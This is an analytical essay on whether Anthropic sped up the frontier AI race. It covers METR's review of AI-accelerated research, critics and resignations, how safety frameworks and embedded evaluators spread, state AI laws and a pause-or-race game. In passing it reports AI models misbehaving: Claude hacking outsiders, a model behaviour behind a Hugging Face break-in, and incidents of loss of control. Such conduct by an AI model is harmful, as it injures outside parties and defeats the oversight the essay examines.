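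More revenue lets a developer buy more computing power and train better models. Without Anthropic, some of its customers would have gone to OpenAI or Google, so not all of its revenue is new to the industry. In the short run, its chip orders mostly take chips that another developer would have used, but over several years, big orders give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. It seems unlikely that OpenAI alone would have raised and spent as much as it and Anthropic have together.

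By 2026 Anthropic was also using Claude to develop the next Claude. METR spent eleven weeks from mid-August reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

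METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that METR considers this figure uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive.

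These figures compare Anthropic only with its own past, and METR's report doesn't cover OpenAI or Google, so they don't show how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. If both rivals sped up by the same amount, Anthropic's absence would have made little direct difference to the frontier, but if neither did, Anthropic alone would have brought the frontier forward by as much as 11 months over that year.

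Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his statement in full. Secrecy does limit the spread of methods, as he suggests, but competitors already know the most useful fact, that the approach works. Secrecy also leaves the public relying on METR's word, and METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own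 safety framework.

### Which counterfactuals the evidence can settle

Dates and test scores can establish what came first and who was ahead. They rule out the idea that Claude set off Google's code red, and they limit any direct speed-up from Anthropic to the length of its lead, which was small in 2024 and, by Amodei's account, several months with Mythos in early 2026. Motives are harder to establish. OpenAI's internal messages from November 2022 would probably show whether it would have launched ChatGPT that month without the rumours about Anthropic. Until those messages become public, the claim that the rumours hastened the launch depends on what unnamed employees remember.

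No document can settle what Anthropic's founders would have done if they hadn't started the company. If they had stayed at OpenAI, the company would have kept the team that built GPT-3 and might have moved faster, with a longer lead over Google. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes the leader more careful, but Amodei had lost faith in OpenAI's leadership. He had also considered DeepMind, and his move there might have prompted Google to act sooner. If the founders had gone into universities or government, the field would probably have moved more slowly. Critics tend to assume something like this last case, while Anthropic's defenders assume that equally capable but less careful people would have taken the founders' place. Neither assumption can be tested, so an estimate of Anthropic's total effect depends heavily on which one a person finds natural.

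### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

The argument became public in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of Encode AI posted a list of nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Two days later, Amodei answered with nine of his own. Calvin's first four complaints were about speed. Anthropic had set up an in-house team to design chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spent heavily on computing to accelerate its own research. It had announced that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.

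Two more complaints concerned a scaling policy in which Anthropic no longer promises to stop unilaterally, and a weaker "compliance framework" with no binding rules on how models are used inside the company. The last three complaints were about politics and concerned the remark about second place, the leaked draft bill, and a letter to Congress. In the letter, which it later walked back, Anthropic blamed Claude's hacking of outsiders on a misconfiguration instead of the model's goals.

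Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and took responsibility for the political mistakes. He called the four items about speed ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. This is a weak answer to the acceleration objection, because critics complain that a company with unusual fears about AI conducts ordinary business, buying chips and automating research as fast as it can.

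His own list is of decisions that cost Anthropic money or goodwill and, he believes, made AI safer. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply.

| Decision | Cost to Anthropic, by Amodei's account | Could it slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53, and other state laws | Political danger | Barely; SB 53 is mostly about disclosure |
| Strict filters on biology questions | Frustrated biologists; rivals sell against it | No |
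| Keeping Mythos from general release from February to June | Much of a lead of several months | It slowed release, not internal use |
| Calling for a government power to block releases | Intense attacks | Only if it becomes law |
| The clash with the Pentagon in February 2026 | Possible serious damage to its future | No |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners it depends on | Yes, in China |
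| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Significant short-term business | Perhaps, in China |
| Long public reports on its models and their risks | A great deal of staff effort | No |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock | No |

Most of these decisions are to Anthropic's credit, but their expense doesn't show that they slowed the race. Of the nine, only the delay to Mythos held back Anthropic's own technology, and Anthropic could still use the model during those four months. The measures aimed at China may have delayed Chinese developers less than Amodei hoped. Constantin notes that by October, Anthropic was warning that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

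Mowshowitz praises Amodei for answering at length and agrees the sacrifices were substantial. He doesn't believe any of them was a scheme, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He also thinks a company can be the best available option and still be inadequate. People who think care and competent execution can solve the problem see Anthropic favorably, while those who think the problem is much harder see its prospects as grim, like everyone else's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the same strategy that induces others to race to the top also induces them to race to superintelligence.

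### The people who left

Several people resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI over such doubts in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February. In a farewell post quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

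Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Amodei told Anderson Cooper that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, but So8res points out that Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

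A few days after the resignation, Amodei published his first essay calling for slower progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) concludes that he agreed with Coxon about the problem and differed only on the remedy, because the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was letting in outside evaluators. That criticism was fair in September, but Anthropic has since gone further, delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

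David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's exit gives some support to the low opinion of OpenAI that Zarkesh thinks has led Anthropic's leaders astray.

Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of the summer, after leading a team that built research infrastructure. In his open letter of 26 November, he calls Anthropic's founding premise sincere and believes Amodei cares immensely about the world. He thinks this sincerity leads to trouble, because people who believe their company will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise that helps do so then seems justified. One of his examples is zero data retention, an arrangement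 under which Anthropic stores nothing that a business customer sends. The company had decided to end it, presumably to make misuse easier to spot, but reversed the decision under competitive pressure.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic accelerated the race by advancing frontier AI itself and by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. It also helped Chinese developers, who trained their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic tries to prevent this by selling nothing to Chinese-controlled companies and spending money to stop distillation.

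Zarkesh worries even more about cooperation. Anthropic justifies its speed by distrusting everyone else, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors, especially Sam Altman, because a more charitable view would make their own work harder to defend. People who think this way will find good arguments against almost any joint slowdown, since every rule favours some company over another. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other directly, and cites *Business Insider* as reporting that Anthropic declined to comment.

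Zarkesh is a good witness to Anthropic's motives. He saw how high the bar was for any decision that might let the company fall behind, and Coxon independently gave the same explanation for the racing. He is a weaker witness to what rivals would have done otherwise. He has talked to many people at other labs since leaving, but he names no launch that Anthropic hastened or agreement that it blocked. His argument about distrust also doesn't show that the distrust is mistaken, because Anthropic's leaders can have a selfish reason to believe that OpenAI is careless and still be right.

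### Leaving or staying

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further than Zarkesh in his 8 October essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Zarkesh still thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to do good, provided that its staff question some of the beliefs that got it there.

The effect of a resignation depends heavily on the job. Losing someone who makes models more capable slows the company slightly until it finds a replacement, but if a safety researcher leaves, new models may come out just as quickly with less checking. Coxon worked on pretraining, and Zarkesh started out in reinforcement learning, another stage of making models more capable. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said but stayed at Anthropic, both lead safety research.

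Marks said he stays because he hopes his work will make extinction less likely, and that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best but admits it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon may have been right to leave, but that would not mean Marks and Hubinger should leave too.

Their case is weaker if safety research itself speeds up the race, as it has at least once. In 2017 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. Amodei was interested in it largely for safety reasons, and he wanted larger language models partly to try it on them. Five years later OpenAI used the same technique to turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT.

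## How safety practices pass from one company to another

Every frontier developer now uses some version of the training method that Amodei and his colleagues published in 2017. Companies were borrowing safety techniques from one another years before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic can't take credit for a practice just because its rivals adopted it. Evidence for a race to the top would have to show that a rival adopted a practice because Anthropic had it, and would otherwise have skipped it or adopted it much later.

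### Recruits, customers and other channels

Amodei thinks safety practices spread mainly through hiring, because recruits who choose Anthropic tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them there. This is plausible because good researchers are scarce and expensive, and a company that keeps losing them for the same reason may find it cheaper to copy the practice than to offer higher pay.

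Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many separate, quiet decisions. The effect is very hard to check for the same reason. He doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that changed its policies in response, and a rival has little reason to admit that it changed a policy to stop losing staff.

He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In April 2025, for example, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained, and Altman soon promised fixes. But customers notice some failures much more than others. Anthropic's strict biology filters hinder ordinary biologists, and its competitors advertise looser ones, so customers in that market are rewarding the less cautious company.

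Published methods are the easiest safety practices to copy. A rival can read a paper on a new safeguard and use it without hiring anybody. The rival also doesn't have to say where the idea came from, so this kind of copying is poorly documented.

Public comparison can embarrass companies, including Anthropic, into improving their safety practices. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised Anthropic for weak tests of whether its models could automate AI research. Industry groups may add to the pressure. The six companies that scored highest on the 2023 White House commitments were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a body that large developers set up to share safety work. However, careful companies may have been more likely to join.

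Law is the only channel that reaches a company with no interest in pleasing recruits, customers or reviewers.

To credit Anthropic with something a rival did, one would want four kinds of evidence:

- Timing: Anthropic had the practice first, and the rival followed soon enough for the example to be a likely reason.
- Likeness: the rival's version shares details that two companies would probably not have invented separately.
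- Statements: the rival's leaders or documents acknowledge the example.
- Other causes: no law, scandal, summit or outside group was pushing both companies the same way at the time.

When one company adopts a safety practice soon after another, the timing alone is weak evidence of influence, because all these companies follow the same news and face the same governments. The most useful evidence is usually about what else could have caused the change, and Anthropic's best-known successes look weakest on that evidence.

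### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework is a policy that links dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic | What else was happening |
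|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | White House commitments in July; British AI summit due in November |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | The British summit had just taken place |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | AI summit in Seoul a few days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Deadline set at Seoul |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, fuller version in August | 17 and 23 | The same deadline |

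The order in which the companies published their safety policies fits Anthropic's account of how the practice spread, and so does the content of the policies. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and finds that they have a similar basic structure. Each company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, and watches for them as its models improve. Anthropic calls the levels at which abilities become dangerous Capability Thresholds, Google DeepMind calls them Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI sorts abilities in its Tracked Categories into High and Critical.

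The concept of a responsible scaling policy came partly from METR, which was then part of another nonprofit and known as ARC Evals. Anthropic later wrote that its own policy followed the spirit of METR's. Companies that share an adviser can produce similar documents without paying attention to one another. Anthropic had announced in March 2023 that it planned to make public commitments of this kind and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models, so it was at least an early and willing adopter of the idea.

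Governments were also pressing companies to adopt safety practices. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, the companies promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cautions that it isn't clear the companies did such work only because of the pledge. It is also unclear whether anything they did after Anthropic's policy came out was only because of that policy. Before the British summit that November, the organisers asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI announced in late October that it was writing what became its framework, only about five weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared, though it may well have started earlier.

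Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework that it had drawn on the wider conversation about "responsible capability scaling", the British government's phrase for such policies. That conversation included Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, so Google DeepMind acknowledged their influence, though only in general terms.

Comparing what companies published before and after the Seoul summit of May 2024 gives a rough way to separate the influence of competitors' example from that of official pressure. Sixteen companies agreed at the summit to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of the twenty that have done so. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before the summit. The other nine published after signing, many in the weeks around the February 2025 deadline.

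Anthropic's example probably influenced the design of the frameworks more than their number. Without it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would likely still have published something in 2024, but the summit's organisers would have had a less developed model to show other companies. That contribution is worthwhile, but much smaller than one might infer from eleven companies following Anthropic's lead.

Companies have copied the outline of safety frameworks more readily than the parts that could stop a release. xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and its fuller version came six months after the Seoul deadline, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having "weak teeth".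 Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Anthropic also weakened its own safety policy. In 2023 it sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define each level before its models reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it did define the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. Its February 2026 rewrite of the policy also dropped the promise to pause.

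If companies copy Anthropic when it tightens a rule, they may also copy it when it loosens one. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that if Anthropic now calls its old commitments unrealistic, others will have an excuse to lower theirs without adding the new reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators traditionally got a finished model shortly before release and had a few days or weeks to test it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Evaluators have to work inside the company to see such problems, since a model can do damage there long before its release and much of the danger depends on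 the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access. They would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control, Nolan reported that morning in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Altman responded the same day in a post that called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and added, "we will do the same" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development*, 2026).

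Judged by the four kinds of evidence, this is the strongest case of Anthropic influencing a rival. Altman replied within hours, used Amodei's terms, and acknowledged that he was following Amodei. He very probably would not have made that promise that Saturday if Amodei hadn't made it first.

OpenAI had already worked with outside evaluators. In February and March, METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators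 find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

That arrangement was much more restrictive than what Altman promised a month later. OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with redactions, and the evaluators could not disclose the redacted material on their own. Still, the visit shows that OpenAI was trying out embedded evaluation before Anthropic's pledge, although Amodei's essay changed the scale of the promise.

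METR's team had started work at Anthropic under the new terms by 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo's arrangement is the best documented of the four, and its team is the same size as METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
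| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records; no access to the staff's Slack messages |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; anyone else requires bringing OpenAI in |
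| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds over feasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic has kept most of its promise. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the METR team got company computers and office space. But "without editorial control" was too strong, because Anthropic can require redactions. It used that power to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative about why its research had sped up. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant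 control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

METR is also the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and those in the lowest need its approval before they publish anything. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he thinks the comparison counts against the company, because big banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. Employee-level access also gives six people more documents than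 they can read, so they will miss things.

OpenAI's version falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors really seem free to talk to employees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest employees to meet, but OpenAI chooses them. Apollo can publish what those employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

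The other engagements are narrower still. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce gets six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broad survey but will look at misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers watch and debug training, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its safety rules.

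Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see all this as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That may prove true, and four credible organisations are doing useful work in the meantime. But OpenAI fired the three over how they shared information in an outside collaboration on safety, which gives the remaining staff a reason to say little to assessors, whether or not the firings were justified.

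OpenAI's November announcement cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, and did not mention Altman's promise. In signing the accord on 29 September, each company agreed to have an independent outsider assess whether its safety controls work. California also sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, over what its attorney general called 80 incidents showing loss of control. Anthropic clearly influenced Altman's September promise, but its influence on OpenAI's later decision to accept outside assessment is much less clear, because by November OpenAI also had political and legal reasons to do so.

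Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Demis Hassabis and Musk both welcomed Amodei's essay, but neither they nor Mark Zuckerberg appears to have promised employee-like access. After a White House meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such an auditor need not work inside the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor and no agreed way of testing.

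### Ideas from elsewhere, and ideas nobody took

Anthropic's rivals have introduced safety practices of their own. In 2018, Google researchers proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model does and where it fails. All the big developers, including Anthropic, now publish some version of them. Google itself hasn't always kept up the practice. Model Republic found that users of Google's Deep Think system seem to have spent a week in early 2026 on a new, unannounced model while Google pointed to tests of the old one.

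Google DeepMind began a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the pilot as a way to build trust in private benchmarks by running them in cryptographically secure environments. In July, Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, had called for a standards body to which developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that he wanted it to test for cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts by models to get around their safeguards. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing an industry-funded body that would evaluate high-risk models. This resembles the "race to the top" that Anthropic's admirers describe, although the July proposal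 came from Google DeepMind.

Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI now prepares an explicit safety assessment before any training run that it expects to raise capabilities significantly, in addition to its checks before release. Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent* quotes his hope that other companies will learn from the approach. OpenAI and Anthropic began testing each other's models at the same time in 2025, so neither could have copied that practice from the other. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* recounts that both companies also signed agreements in 2024 for the US government's AI safety institute to test their models before and after release. A government agency had asked both of them to do this.

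Other companies have not adopted some of Anthropic's more expensive practices. Amodei wrote in his reply to Nathan Calvin, reproduced by Mowshowitz, that as far as he knew Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling to firms under Chinese control, and was still the only one. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead despite that danger. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier company does this in a structured way.

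The pattern is roughly what one would expect if rivals consider how much each practice would burden them. Publishing a framework takes some staff time and earns a company a good deal of credit, whereas refusing Chinese customers loses revenue and blocking borderline biology questions annoys paying scientists. Anthropic's example seems to work best for practices that are easy to follow. Unfortunately, those are the practices that rivals would have been most likely to adopt without it.

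### Why the slowest company matters

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a related objection in his April 2025 essay *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*. He accepts that competition can make companies safer, but argues that it doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He calls this the adoption problem, because every relevant developer has to use good enough practices. He wrote that if AI safety is a race to the top, "it's not a very fast one." Meta took 17 months to publish even a framework.

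The last company to adopt a safety practice can matter more than the first. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers have independent chances of causing a catastrophe, 1% each for four of them and 10% for the fifth. The total risk is 13.5%. If the four safer companies adopt a practice that halves their risk, the total falls only to 11.8%. If instead only the fifth company improves, and its risk drops to 1%, the total falls to 4.9%.

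Adler proposes pairing the race to the top with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum practices that every frontier developer must follow. He credits Anthropic with never having claimed, as far as he knows, that its example would be enough. Amodei doesn't think it is enough now, since his November essay proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The two therefore disagree about emphasis, but the difference affects how to judge Anthropic. If most of the benefit comes from laws, what the company does in state capitals matters more than what its recruits tell Google.

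### From company policy to state law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, is similar. Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and for the European Union's rules. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

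Legislation is probably the most important way Anthropic's example has spread. Legislators find it easier to require something that several companies already do, because nobody can say it is impossible. The law then applies to developers that would never have adopted the practice voluntarily. It doesn't ensure that their safety frameworks are good, because each company still writes its own. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so the states may be unable to hold it to the more demanding promises in its main policy.

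Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which covers developers with revenues over $500 million and adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that the state Senate passed it 52 to 5 in May, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. From January 2027, developers will also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if people may be in imminent danger.

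The two companies disagreed over legislation in Massachusetts. In July the state Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent reviewers to assess the catastrophic risks of frontier models at least once every 120 days. The reviewers would check whether a model could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage, and would not have to accept the developer's own guidelines as the standard. The state would publish the results but could not use them to halt development.

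Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). OpenAI wants states to copy Illinois instead. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also argues that the reviews would delay models that defend against cyberattacks. Google sides with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

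Fowler's comparison is a fair description, but it doesn't clearly support his conclusion. An annual check of whether a company follows its own rules is of little use if the rules are weak, and a model released in February could be obsolete before an inspection in December. His point about delay is stronger. If reviewers were slow and a company felt it had to wait for them, a defensive model could reach hospitals and banks weeks after attackers had something comparable.

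The proposal may never become law. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House version of the bill contains no AI provisions and that negotiators from the two chambers had still not agreed in early December. The bill dies if they don't agree by 5 January 2027.

Companies had safety frameworks two years before SB 53, but legislators do not always follow companies' example. Illinois legislators voted for outside audits in May 2026, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for frequent independent reviews in July, both before Anthropic promised in September to embed evaluators. A company that expects such a requirement has good reason to volunteer early, while it can still choose the terms.

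### Lobbying and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accuses the large AI companies of using safety as a pretext for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them for their own benefit. *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026) cites *Financial Times* reporting that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2026, about triple what it had spent a year earlier, and that OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about double. The *Financial Times* concluded that both companies want to prevent excessive regulation and to have more say over the rules that do pass.

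Election spending is much larger. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a group on the other side, wants one national standard to replace state laws. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations aren't OpenAI's policy, but they make it harder to fully trust the company's support for state laws. Meta has set up its own political groups to back candidates friendly to AI companies.

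Critics who allege regulatory capture usually argue that safety rules shut out smaller rivals. Shaw Local reports that Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected to the Illinois audits as an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers on staff.

His objection doesn't fit the Illinois law very well, because the law's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt a start-up too small to have a lawyer. The threshold could still matter to a fast-growing challenger, which would have to build a compliance department at about the time it began to threaten the leaders. Large developers had little to change, so they could easily support the law, whether for safety or for competitive advantage. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's state government relations, said that the law mirrors testing that leading companies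 already do voluntarily, according to SoylentNews.

The big companies also disagree with one another far more than a simple theory of regulatory capture would predict. A trade group whose members include Google and Apple opposed the Illinois bill, saying it would expose sensitive systems to untested auditors. Zuckerberg accepts independent evaluation but thinks competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to be safe. Meta also fears that rules written in advance would favour large closed developers over the open ones it has encouraged.

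Anthropic could gain from a strict rule that it finds easier to meet than OpenAI or Google does, even if no start-up ever has to comply. Frequent outside reviews, for example, would cost Anthropic money, but they would cost more for a company with less practice at hosting reviewers. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic supports such a rule for this advantage or to raise everyone's standards, and its leaders may not be able to separate the two motives themselves. Its leaked draft of federal legislation, which would have overridden significant parts of state law, is a reason not to assume that it only wants to raise standards.

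The motive matters less to the public than whether the rule would catch dangerous models at a reasonable cost. The Massachusetts proposal looks fairly good by that measure. Reviewers would use their own standards to assess models, including Anthropic's, and the state would have to publish what they find.

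## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

A law like the Massachusetts proposal would bind every frontier developer. Until one passes, each company has to decide how much to promise while its rivals are free to promise nothing. It can make a unilateral commitment, which applies whatever its rivals do, or a conditional one, which applies only if they meet a stated condition, such as having comparable safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic made the industry's best-known unilateral commitment, to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with conditional ones.

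### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 4, counting everything it values, including survival. If both race, each gets 2. A company that pauses alone gets 0, because it loses its business and the danger remains. The right choice depends on what a company gets for racing alone.

| A company's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
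|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 5 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose two companies each get 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, and a company that pauses alone gets 0. If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 4p on average. If racing alone is worth 3, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so pausing is better when p is above two thirds. If racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p however likely the rival is to pause. Both companies then race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both paused.

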